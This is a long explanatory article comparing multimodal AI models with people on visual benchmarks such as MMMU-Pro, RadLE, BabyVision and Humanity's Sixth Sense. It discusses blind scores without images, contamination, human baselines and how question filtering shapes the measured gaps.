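| VILA-1.5-40B | 51.9% | 46.8% | 35.9% | 14.1% |

These models scored 4 to 5 points lower after filtering. The medium students scored only half a point lower on the filtered questions that they had answered, so the filter mostly removed questions that were easy for models in particular.

GPT-4o's score fell most, by 10.7 points, when the number of options rose from four to ten, and fewer lucky guesses would explain about half of that loss. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, a score of 64.7% with four options would mean that GPT-4o knew about 53% of the answers. With ten options, the same knowledge would give 59.0%, but GPT-4o scored 54.0%. The other 5 points probably come from questions it had solved by eliminating weak options or picking the closest one, a habit Yue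 and colleagues noticed in its responses.

The screenshot version makes a model read the question and find the figure in a single image. This added work lowered GPT-4o's score by 4.3 points and VILA-1.5-40B's by 21.8, leaving VILA barely above chance. Shortcuts like the bacteriophage one still work, because a model that can read the options in the image can still pick the only plausible order.

Trouble reading the text explains little of this loss. GPT-4o transcribed the questions with 92.3% accuracy, and telling it to transcribe the text before answering raised its score only from 49.4% to 49.7%. The same instruction changed the scores of Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini by less than a point. LLaVA-OneVision-72B transcribed about as accurately as InternVL2-Llama3-76B (both around 88%) but scored 14 points lower on the questions.

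### What do recent models score without images?

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, reran four leading models on six benchmarks with the images removed. They kept the questions unchanged and didn't tell the models that the images were missing. For three of the models, they report how many of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions each answered correctly. The blind shares below assume a chance level of 24.9%.

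| Model | With images | Without images | Blind share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% (829 questions) | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% (858 questions) | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% (772 questions) | 0.35 |

These models answered nearly half the questions correctly without seeing the images, even though the benchmark's builders had tried to remove questions that text-only models could answer.

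The blind shares are uncertain because the question format is unclear. Asadi and colleagues describe MMMU-Pro as a four-option test, but their scores with images are about 7 points below Vals AI's four-option scores for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. If their scores with images came from the harder official version, the table overstates the blind shares, and using Vals AI's scores instead would reduce them to 0.39 for GPT-5.1 and 0.32 for Gemini 3 Pro. If every run used ten options, random guessing would score 12.8% and the three shares in the table would rise to 0.56, 0.67 and 0.47.

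Asadi and colleagues report that on every benchmark, each model's score without the images was larger than the accuracy it gained from seeing them. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored 47.9 points without the images and gained 28.1 from them. But the 47.9 includes points a model could get by guessing. With four options, GPT-5.1 scored 23.0 points above chance without the images, less than the 28.1 they added. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures are 19.7 and 36.4. After subtracting chance, only Gemini 2.5 Pro got more from the text than from the images.

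Luck also affects the cleaned version of MMMU-Pro that Asadi and colleagues made. They removed every question that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 428, or about a quarter. Some of the removed questions may still need their images, because a model can guess correctly. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions (1 − 0.75³), and the method would remove all of those.

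All three models failed the 428 remaining questions without the images. With the images, GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% on them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 68.2% and Gemini 3 Pro 72.8%, far above chance. This is good evidence that the models get a lot of information from the images.

The wording of a blind test also affects the score. Asadi and colleagues also ran GPT-5.1 with a note saying that the image was missing and instructing it to guess. It did worse with the note than without it in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, and better in five. When the prompt didn't mention that the image was missing, models often described one anyway. On 200 questions written to test for this, they confidently described non-existent images more than 60% of the time on average. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that behaves as if it had an image picks up cues that it ignores when told to guess, though they acknowledge that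 this is an inference. A simpler possibility is that a model told to guess puts less effort into its reasoning. Under either explanation, blind tests that ask for a guess may underestimate how well a model can score from the text alone.

*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result on the original MMMU with five smaller models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. With eight attempts per question without the image, the models averaged 51.2%, about 16 points above GPT-4's blind score in 2023. Some of the rise in MMMU scores since then must therefore reflect better use of the text. On AI2D, the benchmark of school-science diagrams, the blind average was 66.7%.

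Yuan and colleagues then filtered 18 benchmarks, removing questions that the five models could answer without the image, questions that nearly every model got right with it, and faulty questions. Only 15.7% of the MMMU questions survived all three filters. On MMMU and MMMU-Pro together, the average score of 27 models fell from 72.9% to 40.3%. Blind answering accounts for at most part of that drop, because removing the easiest questions lowers any score. The ranking of the models across all 18 benchmarks hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.98), which suggests that text shortcuts raise most models' scores without much affecting their ranking.

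Models don't always score high on this kind of test without the images. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark modelled on MMMU, reports that Gemini 3 Flash fell from 45.15% to 20.43% without them. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) presents a benchmark checked for questions answerable from text. On the plainest version of each question, open models lost 34 to 61 points without the image. The paper didn't test the proprietary models without images.

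### Do models reason from the image or from a description of it?

A model might put an image's contents into words and then reason only from the words. A blind test can't detect this, because the model still needs the image at the start. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) tested for it by replacing each image with a caption written by another model, Qwen-VL-Max. Qwen3-VL-32B lost less than 6.35% on MMMU, MMMU-Pro and MathVista when it was given the captions instead of the images.

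In 2023, Yue and colleagues gave FLAN-T5-XXL image captions written by LLaVA-1.5, and its MMMU test score rose only from 31.2% to 31.9%. They concluded that the benchmark required models to interpret text and images together. The 2026 result suggests that a good enough description can replace most of the images, although Qwen-VL-Max still had to see each image to describe it.

The same paper introduces VisReason, a benchmark of 1,505 questions on which captions work much less well. The questions come from websites and Chinese civil service exams, and reviewers removed those that needed outside knowledge or that test-takers could answer from the text alone. Tasks include spotting the differences between two pictures, counting patterns and working out the rule behind a series of shapes. Replacing the images with captions reduced Qwen3-VL-32B's score by 48.12%, which must be a relative drop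 because the model's thinking version scores only 22.1% with the images.

People scored 71.4% on VisReason. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 47.5%, and GPT-5.2 scored 35.5%. Gemini 3 Pro came close to people at working out where a photograph was taken, a task where wide knowledge helps, scoring 76.0% to their 80.0%. People scored 77.4% at spotting differences, while no model reached 5%.

Some of that gap may come from the answer format. In the spot-the-difference task, a model has to give the coordinates of a box around each difference, and the box counts only if it overlaps the correct one closely enough, so a model could detect a difference and still get no credit. The researchers also ran GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro at low reasoning effort to save money. GPT-5-mini improved from 28.1% to 33.2% when they raised its effort from low to high, so Gemini 3 Pro might have gained a few points too,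 but probably not the 24 it needed to match people.

In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) investigated where models' reasoning goes wrong by using o4-mini to break mathematics and logic problems into smaller questions, or probes. A visual probe might ask which shapes in a diagram are similar, and a textual one might ask for the solution to the resulting equation. On average, models scored about 20 points lower on the visual probes. This gap alone doesn't prove that vision is the weak point, because the visual probes may have been harder. Stronger evidence is that a model's score on the visual probes predicted its score on the original problems better than its score on the textual probes did.

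Jin and colleagues also divided models' written reasoning into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark where a model questioned its reading of the image or its own logic. Doubts about the logic were most common around the middle, while doubts about the image became steadily rarer as the reasoning went on. This decline may be harmless, since someone who has copied the right numbers from a table has no need to keep looking at it. But a misreading at the start can go uncorrected through a long chain of careful reasoning, as it did when GPT-4V took the wrong opening balance from the trial balance. When Jin and colleagues hid essential parts of the images, the models expressed more doubt but seldom declined to answer. Most of the models they tested date from 2024 and 2025.

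Sometimes a model can read the image but fails at the reasoning. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same questions presented as text and as pictures of text. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.6% with text and 30.7% with pictures. When it first transcribed each picture and then received its own transcription as a new question, it scored 94.8%, so it could evidently read the problems. The main difference was that models skipped the working when the question came as a picture, writing answers 5 to 19 times shorter.

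The problem was much smaller in GPT-5.2, the strongest model that Sun and colleagues tested. It scored 95.8% on GSM8K with text and 96.5% with images, and images lowered its scores on three other tests by only one or two points. On real documents, it scored 25 points higher with page images than with text when asked about scientific papers, but 26 points lower when asked about Wikipedia pages. A low score on questions presented as images, including those in MMMU-Pro's screenshot version, can therefore reflect too little reasoning as well as poor vision.

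### Have the models seen the questions before?

A blind test can't distinguish general knowledge from contamination. A model will answer the bacteriophage question correctly without the figure if it either memorized the answer during training or learned how viruses reproduce.

One check is to compare scores on MMMU's public validation set with scores on its withheld test set. The two sets weight the disciplines differently, so this comparison, which is not in the MMMU paper, reweights each model's test results to match the validation set's mix of disciplines. After reweighting, the ten multimodal models in the paper's main table that Yue and colleagues tested themselves score on average only 0.3 points higher on the validation set. The seven whose developers supplied both scores all do better on the validation set, by 2.4 to 4.3 points and by about 3 on average.

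Contamination could explain the three-point difference, but so could ordinary tuning of prompts and settings, which Yue and colleagues intended the validation set for. The difference is small beside the 20-point gaps of early 2024, but it is about the size of GPT-5.1's 2.8-point lead over the medium students on the same public set. The paper's table gives no test scores for OpenAI or Anthropic models after GPT-4V, so the same comparison can't be made for those later models.

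This comparison also misses leaks that affect both sets equally, such as source textbooks in the training data.

Asadi and colleagues report more recent but indirect evidence. They found that naming the benchmark in the prompt significantly raised the models' accuracy, and they suggest that the models had learned the benchmarks' typical patterns and seen some leaked test questions. However, a benchmark's name also indicates the subject and difficulty of its questions, which might help a model even if it had never seen them.

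They also showed that a model can do very well without seeing the images, even when no test questions have leaked into its training data. They took a small text-only model released a year before ReXVQA, a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, and trained it on the benchmark's public training questions with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned from the wording of the questions and options which answers tended to be right.

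TS-Guessing, which hides an answer option and asks the model to fill it in, could give more direct evidence of whether a model has seen MMMU-Pro. Reviewers and GPT-4o created the benchmark's added options in 2024, so a model that reproduced a hidden option verbatim would probably have seen MMMU-Pro itself and not just the original textbook.

### Does a high blind score mean that a model can't see?

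In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues from the chest X-ray result that "something is deeply wrong". He is right about that benchmark, since a model shouldn't be able to pass a test of reading X-rays without seeing the X-rays. But the model that passed was text-only and trained on the benchmark's questions, so its success is weak evidence of how well GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Pro can see.

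A correct blind answer shows that a model didn't need the image, but the model may still use the image when it is there. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that a model's response to a question with an image doesn't show whether the model used it. Asadi and colleagues found that models describe missing images as fluently as real ones, so a model's written reasoning doesn't show this either.

A high blind score reduces how much of a result one can credit to vision. If GPT-5.1's blind share on MMMU-Pro is about 0.45, its score of 76.0% is weaker evidence of visual ability than it looks. However, its 67.1% on the questions that all three models failed blind is hard to explain without some visual ability.

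Like models, people use the answer options and background knowledge. Anyone who has studied American history can answer the Grange question without the cartoon. *GroupToM-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about groups of people, is one of the few studies to remove the images for people as well as models. Without them, people's scores fell by 4.0 points and GPT-4o's by 1.9. The researchers conclude that people make more use of visual cues. The larger human drop fits that conclusion, but it is still small, which means that most of the questions didn't need the images.

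The students who set MMMU's human baseline always had the images, so we don't know how they would have scored without them. They might have scored fairly high, since they were answering questions in their own subjects and had textbooks at hand. Without that score, we can't tell how much of a model's lead over them comes from reading the images better and how much from knowing more.

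## On which visual tasks do people still lead?

People still lead on difficult medical scans. They also lead, often by a wider margin, on visual judgements that need no training, such as following one line through a tangle or working out whether a diver can see a fish. Their lead on medical scans has shrunk quickly, and some specialists no longer lead. On a 2025 test of laboratory problems, one model scored about twice as high as expert virologists.

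### Radiologists and difficult scans

MMMU's human baseline came from students, whereas *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with practising radiologists. Doctors from several institutions sent in scans, and two board-certified radiologists chose 50 hard ones. Each scan had to have a single diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone.

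Four board-certified radiologists and four trainees gave one diagnosis per case. Each model did the same three times through its ordinary web interface. Experts who didn't know whose answers they were marking gave one point for the exact diagnosis and half a point for a partly correct one. The cases had no answer options, so guessing would score close to zero.

| Scan | Cases | Radiologists | Trainees | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
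|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 24 | 79% | 57% | 22% | 29% |
| MRI | 13 | 98% | 58% | 45% | 35% |
| X-ray | 13 | 89% | 53% | 31% | 22% |
| All, as reported | 50 | 83% | 45% | 30% | 29% |
| All, recalculated from the rows above | 50 | 87% | 56% | 30% | 29% |

GPT-5, the best of the five models, scored 53 points below the radiologists, a normalised gap of about 0.64. OpenAI's o3 scored 23%, Grok 4 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 1%.

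The trainees' overall score of 45% can't be right if the rest of the table is, because they scored between 53% and 58% on every type of scan. Weighting those scores by the number of cases gives 56%. The same calculation raises the radiologists' overall score to 87% and leaves the two models' scores unchanged. Datta and colleagues also break the results down by body system, and the trainees scored above 50% for every one.

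The discrepancy affects a later claim that Gemini 3 Pro outscored radiology trainees. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, November 2025) reports that Google's model scored 51% on the same 50 cases through the web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the programming interface (API). Both scores beat the 45% reported for trainees, but if the trainees really scored 56%, the model was only about level with them. With 50 cases, the standard error of a score near 57% is about 7 points, so the data couldn't separate the model from the trainees anyway.

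The evidence of rapid progress is stronger. The best model trailed the radiologists by 53 points in August 2025 and by 26 in November. Gemini 3 Pro correctly diagnosed a case of acute appendicitis that GPT-5 had missed. GPT-5 had failed to locate the appendix reliably and alternated between two other bowel conditions before choosing one. Gemini 3 Pro located the appendix, described the inflammation around it and ruled out the alternatives.

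### Does a radiologist know when to say "I don't know"?

A larger version of the test followed in 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, RadLE 2.0 has 200 cases, and its developers compared 16 models with a panel of radiologists. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models, almost level with the radiologists.

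The main score also depends on confidence. Readers rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4, or answer "I don't know". A correct answer at high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

The maximum is 10 points per case. Suppose a reader answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 120 right. The reader earns 1,200 points and loses 800 for the 80 errors, for a score of 400. Another reader also gets 120 right but says "I don't know" on 40 of the other 80 cases, and so scores 800. Both have a raw accuracy of 60%, but the second would do much less harm in a hospital.

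This scoring may also help explain why the same model was 26 points behind radiologists on the first version and nearly level on the second. An "I don't know" can't count as a correct diagnosis, so a cautious radiologist loses raw accuracy relative to a model that guesses. The two versions also use different cases, so their results don't measure progress over time.

Models can look better on board exams. Morton reports in *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam* that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of eight models on Japan's exam for diagnostic radiologists, and that the researchers described a substantial leap since their 2024 study. The same two models scored 23% and 29% on the first version of RadLE. A board exam has to cover what every qualified radiologist should know, whereas RadLE's builders chose cases that separate experts from novices.

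### Virologists and other laboratory scientists

On the Virology Capabilities Test, however, o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1%. The test, which Götting, Medeiros and colleagues published in 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. The experts could use the internet and answered questions chosen to match their own specialities.

The test measures knowledge and troubleshooting as well as vision, so it doesn't show that o3 reads laboratory images better than a virologist. A human score of 22% also raises more doubt about the questions than a score of 83% would. Still, the virologists worked in their own fields and had reference material available, so this was a demanding comparison for the model.

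*VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, focuses on reading images. Its 161 tasks use the kinds of images biotech scientists work with, such as gels, microscope pictures and maps of DNA molecules. The researchers write that scientists with the relevant expertise find the tasks straightforward, but the abstract gives no human score.

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), an independent version from November, gives no human score either. Each model tried each task three times with image tools available and got credit only if it was right every time. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63%.

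These figures are lower than the models' accuracy on a single attempt, which would be the natural comparison for a person who answers once. GPT-6 Astra solved about three-quarters of the tasks at least once in three tries. It solved about 12% of the tasks only once or twice, so its average accuracy was probably between 67% and 71%. If scientists really do find the tasks easy, they would score well above that, but someone would need to test them to confirm it.

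In one VIALS task, a model inspected an image carefully and still got the answer wrong. The task is to estimate the molecular weight of one numbered spot in an image of a gel, which separates proteins by weight. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image and gave the right range, 40–50 kilodaltons, in six turns. Grok 4.7 used 27 turns, drew grids and reference lines, and answered 50–70. Artificial Analysis suggests that Grok went by the position of the printed number and the arrow instead of the faint spot the arrow pointed to.

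### Puzzles for children

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests visual skills that people develop before or alongside language. The researchers took task types from textbooks for children under 12 and from standard tests of visual development, then searched the internet for similar images. Two independent experts had to agree on the answer to each of the final 388 questions.

Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered every question and averaged 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. The gap varied widely across the 22 task types, six of which appear below.

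| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Count blocks in a 3D stack | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Match a 3D object to a view of it | 93.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Logic patterns | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| Lines observation | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% |

The types average fewer than 20 questions each, so the score for any one type is rough. But the largest gaps in the table, 65 to 80 points for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, are far too big to be noise. Models did better on patterns that follow a rule that can be put into words, such as a shape that turns by the same angle at each step.

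Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to 80 children, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the six-year-olds.

The comparison with children is much less precise than the one with adults. It used 20 questions, so a 20-point lead amounts to four questions. The children also came from a single school population, as Chen and colleagues note. The adult comparison has neither weakness, but all the models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones may well score higher.

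### Illusions and six-fingered hands

Models often say that a hand has five fingers when the picture shows six. *Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIA-Bench, which tests such cases with 1,004 multiple-choice questions about optical illusions and pictures that violate common sense. To answer correctly, a test-taker has to rely on what the image shows rather than what is usually true.

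People scored 93.30%, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 69.23%. Guessing would score 29.13%. The normalised gap, which is the difference between the human and model scores divided by the difference between the human score and guessing, is therefore 0.38. Claude 3 Opus had about the same normalised gap on MMMU in 2024.

Part of the 24-point gap comes from the scoring. Hou and colleagues marked every response twice, once with a program that looks for an option letter and once with a language model as judge, and averaged the results. On motion illusions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.87% with the program and 99.36% with the judge, evidently because the program failed to read many correct answers. If only the judge's marks are used, Gemini 3 Pro's average rises to 73.7% and the gap falls to just under 20 points.

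The gap also depends on the type of picture. On geometric and spatial illusions, o4-mini scored 97.16%, close to the human score of 98.75%. On anomalies such as a six-fingered hand, people scored 87.45% and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 44%. o3 scored 22.01% on the anomalies, below the 28.45% expected from guessing, which suggests that its knowledge of what is normal led to wrong answers.

High scores on the motion illusions are weak evidence that a model can interpret the images, because GPT-4 Turbo scored 87.95% on those questions without them. Well-known motion illusions are static pictures that seem to move, so a model that has read about them may know what to answer.

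Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.01% without that instruction and 54.86% with it. The model reasons before answering by default, so the instruction may have changed little.

### What a scene implies

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) is the widest recent test of everyday visual inference. Its questions are about things that a picture or video implies but doesn't show, such as whether a car can fit between two parked ones, or why someone chasing a bus stopped running. They fall into four domains: time and causes, physical space, social understanding, and context.

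Trained annotators wrote 3,466 tasks. Three rounds of reviewers then rejected any task that needed specialist knowledge, had more than one reasonable answer or became obvious once part of the image was enlarged. The first round left 1,164 tasks, the second 559 and the third 522, or 15.1% of the original. BLINK, by contrast, mostly tests judgements about what is already visible.

Models answer in their own words, and Claude Opus 5 judges each answer against a rubric the annotators wrote. The answer has to meet every condition in the rubric, though nearly three-quarters of the tasks have only one. Each model attempts each task three times, and its score is the average.

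| | People | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra without the images or videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 93.1% | 53.6% | 6.6% |
| Images (288) | 94.1% | 55.6% | 2.4% |
| Videos (234) | 91.9% | 51.1% | 11.7% |
| Time and causes | 97.0% | 58.2% | 9.5% |
| Physical space | 94.9% | 53.6% | 5.5% |
| Social understanding | 89.1% | 46.1% | 4.8% |
| Context | 89.2% | 55.6% | 6.5% |

GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 39.5 points below people. Most models scored below 40%. Social understanding was the weakest domain for 21 of the 25.

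Scores rose with each version, from 23.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 30.5% for Opus 5 and 44.6% for Opus 5.5. This narrowed the gap to people by 21 points, but even Opus 5.5 remains far behind them.

The very low score without the images is good evidence that the answers aren't in the questions, but it probably understates what a model could get from text alone. Guo and colleagues had told the model not to guess if it lacked the information. Asadi and colleagues found a similar effect on MMMU-Pro, where GPT-5.1 usually scored lower when told that the image was missing. GPT-6 Astra still answered 67 of the 522 tasks correctly at least once in three attempts, and four of them correctly every time. Most of the 67 were two-way questions, such as whether a rower passed in front of a boat or behind it.

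### What do the models get wrong?

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failed answers from 24 models by their main cause. They attribute 53% to perception, which includes misidentifying a person or misjudging which way something faces. Another 41% come from failing to infer what the scene doesn't show, such as someone's intention or what happened earlier. Reasoning errors account for 5%. The most common specific cause was missing the decisive clue (21%).

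One task is to determine whether a diver can see a black fish above some coral. GPT-6 Astra answered that nothing blocks the diver's view, but the diver is swimming to the right and the fish is behind the diver. Another task is to determine whether the letter T from a shop sign would hit a stop sign if it fell straight down. GPT-6 Astra answered that it would, because the two were vertically aligned. According to the reference answer, the T is not directly above the stop sign and would miss it.

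The 5% of errors attributed to reasoning is probably too low. Claude Opus 5 assigned the causes from the question, the reference answer and the model's final answer, without the image or the model's working. If a model correctly identified which way the diver was swimming but then reasoned badly, its final answer would look the same as a misreading. Annotators attributed 26% of the GPT-4V errors they examined on MMMU to reasoning, but the questions there required far more of it.

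Why models fail depends strongly on the task. On tasks that at least five models failed, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason. This suggests that today's models from different companies share weaknesses.

### Do tools and longer thinking help?

Guo and colleagues also ran four models inside software that lets them crop, enlarge and measure images over many steps. On a subset of 388 tasks, this raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.8% to 51.3% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 41.2% to 57.7%. OpenAI's models gained less. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 28.4% to 35.8%, and GPT-6 Astra rose from 54.4% to 59.3%, the highest score of the four.

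Claude Opus 5's 20-point gain took about 14 times as much thinking. The tools mainly helped models notice details they had missed. Across the four models, cases in which a model overlooked the decisive clue fell from 154 to 110. Errors in which a model mistook overlap in the picture for alignment in real space barely changed, from 102 to 101, because enlarging a flat picture adds no information about depth.

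Measuring can even make such an error more convincing. One task is to say where a hanging light bulb would land, relative to a bald man's body, if it fell. Without tools, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered that the bulb would land behind him. With tools, it measured the bulb's position and drew a vertical line down the picture that crossed the man's head. It considered that the bulb might be hanging behind him, but rejected this and answered that the bulb would hit his head.

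More reasoning effort helped the Claude models less than tools did. Going from the lowest to the highest effort raised GPT-6 Astra's average score by about 11 points, Claude Opus 5.5's by 6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash's by 3. These averages are calculated from Guo and colleagues' figures for the four domains. Scores on some types of task fell with more effort, including a 14-point drop for GPT-6 Astra on questions about past events. That type has only 50 tasks, with one attempt each, so the drop could be due to chance.

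GPT-6 Astra receives a video as a series of still frames. Its score on the video tasks rose by 17.9 points when the limit went from 10 frames to 500, and most of that gain came by 100 frames. Missing frames can't explain the overall gap, however, because people were also 38.5 points ahead on single images.

### How solid is the 40-point lead?

The human score in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* comes from 20 annotators whom Guo and colleagues recruited through a professional data-annotation company. They may therefore be better than most people at giving complete, precise answers. It is unclear from the paper whether any of them had also written or reviewed tasks. Any who had would know what kind of answer the rubrics reward, and might have recognised a few questions.

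The reported counts are consistent with one human answer per task. The average is still fairly precise, with a standard error of about 1.1 points, but one answer per task isn't enough to measure how much people differ. Someone from another culture might read a social scene differently. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the results on beliefs and intentions as agreement with the annotators' judgement.

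Keeping only the tasks that all reviewers approve also raises the human score. Suppose half of the drafted tasks are clear, so that 95% of people give the reference answer, and the other half are doubtful, so that only 60% do. People would average 77.5% on the whole set. Three reviewers would unanimously approve about 86% of the clear tasks and 22% of the doubtful ones, and people would average 88% on the tasks that remain.

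A rule like this is necessary because a question on which people disagree has no clear right answer to mark a model against. It doesn't lower the models' scores as discarding every task a model can solve would, and Guo and colleagues describe no step of that kind in their selection process. But because of the rule, 93.1% is a score on scenes that people find clear, and everyday life also includes many unclear ones.

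Some of the approved answers are still debatable. One question is whether two more books would fit in front of a light-blue book on a shelf. GPT-6 Astra's answer was no, because there was too little space. The reference answer is yes, if someone first pushes the other books along and stands them upright. Another question is what caused a pile of debris, and the expected answer is that nobody can tell from the picture.

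Cases like these can't account for much of the gap, because people gave the expected answer 93.1% of the time. The same applies to mistakes by the judge. If it often rejected good answers, people would have scored lower too, provided it marked their answers the same way. Guo and colleagues had two judges from other companies re-mark five of the models' answers. The stricter of the two gave scores about 2.4 points lower, the ranking stayed the same, and none of the three judges clearly favoured its own company's models.

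Accounting for these objections could plausibly lower the human score by several points, and perhaps by 10 or more if the 20 annotators were unusually well prepared. Even if ordinary people scored 80%, they would lead GPT-6 Astra by 26 points.

### Why can a model pass a college exam and fail to trace a line?

Much of the information in an exam image can be put into words. A trial balance is a list of names and numbers, and a model that has read them correctly can do the rest of the reasoning in text. That is why replacing the images with captions lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's score only slightly on MMMU but by a large amount on VisReason. Exam questions also test knowledge, which models acquire from far more text than any student could read.

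A tangled line is much harder to describe. In one BabyVision puzzle, three lines wind from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro Preview described the cup's route as running left from the starting dot, down the outside, along the bottom and up to the green bin, but the correct bin was blue. The model had switched to another line at a crossing. It also matched the apple core to the wrong bin.

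Even a small error rate adds up quickly in such a task. A model that picks the right continuation at 90% of the crossings has a 35% chance of getting through ten of them without a mistake. At 99%, the chance rises to 90%. A person can follow the line with their eyes or a finger, and rarely has to decide which way it goes at a crossing.

Chen and colleagues think models fail at these tasks because they compress the picture into words and lose the exact contours, whereas people compare shapes and follow curves directly. This fits their finding that longer reasoning helped only modestly, since it produces more words about the same imperfect reading of the picture. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-235B scored 22.2% on BabyVision, against 19.5% for the non-thinking version.

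Chen and colleagues also tested three image generators, which had to mark the solution on the picture instead of answering in words. The best one, Nano Banana Pro, solved 18.3% of 280 adapted questions, and all three scored zero on the mazes and on connecting lines. These results suggest that the difficulty begins before a model puts anything into words. They aren't a direct test of whether words are the whole problem, because the image generators were different models from the ones that answered in words.

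Part of the loss may occur when a model first encodes the image. A transformer receives a picture as patches, and the encoding of a patch where two lines cross has to record which line continues where. Training may not reward this much, because captions and textbook questions usually depend on what is in a picture and seldom on the exact path of a curve. No experiment described here separates these two possibilities. The pictures do contain the necessary information, since adults solved 95% of the mazes.

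## What does the pace of closure imply for measuring progress?

On MMMU, models trailed the typical student by 26 points and caught up in about 17 months. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, people still lead by about 40 points. Such results are weaker evidence than they seem that a large gap at launch reveals a lasting limit, that a steep trend is likely to continue, that a model passing the human score is an expert, or that a test people find easy is likely to stay hard for models.

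### Does a large gap at launch show a lasting limit?

On some benchmarks, builders create part of the gap by keeping only questions that models fail. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, and the builders draft 1,000 questions. They run the model once, discard the 500 or so that it gets right and publish the rest. The model scores 0% on the published questions in that run, but would score about 50% in a second run, even though the model has not changed.

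The size of this effect depends on how consistent the model is. If pᵢ is its chance of answering question i correctly, and the builders keep every question it fails once, its expected score on a rerun is

rerun score = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σ (1 − pᵢ)

A model that always solves half of the drafted questions and never solves the other half also starts at 50%, but its rerun score is zero. A model with a 90% chance of solving each question in one half and a 10% chance of solving each question in the other would score 18% on the rerun.

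ZeroBench, a set of 100 hard visual questions that its builders filtered against leading models, shows how large the effect was in one case. All 20 models in the first test scored 0% on a single attempt. The researchers also sampled five answers per question with some randomness. Google's Gemini 2 Flash Thinking did best, getting seven questions right at least once but none all five times, so its average per attempt was between 1.4% (7 correct answers out of 500) and 5.6% (28 out of 500). Luck in the selection explains at most a few points of that gap, and the rest was consistent failure. *ZeroBench*, the paper about the benchmark, reports that over the following year the best results rose to 19% of questions solved at least once in five attempts and 6% solved every time.

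Selecting questions that models fail can mislead readers even when the failures are consistent, because readers don't see the questions the builders discarded. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has 2,500 questions from more than a hundred academic subjects, about 14% of them with images. Its contributors made over 70,000 attempts to write a question that leading models couldn't answer, and about 13,000 succeeded. GPT-4o then scored 2.7% on the final set and o1 scored 8.0%. The paper calls these low scores "partially by design" and attributes the few correct answers to noise. Since most of the attempts failed to stump the models, GPT-4o's 2.7% can't be taken as its score on the questions experts would ordinarily ask.

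Filtering affects some models more than others. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four text benchmarks with each of 18 models in turn. On one benchmark, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Scores fell more for models built on the same base as the filtering model, and the ranking of the other models changed with the choice of filter. Filtering also kept a disproportionate share of questions on which human annotators had disagreed, so people would probably have scored lower on the filtered benchmarks too.

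*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) describes how the text benchmark TruthfulQA was built. Its builders discarded questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, then wrote new, unfiltered questions inspired by the rest. Other GPT-3 models score significantly better on the unfiltered questions than on the filtered ones. The version used for filtering is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the selection to measure its effect exactly.

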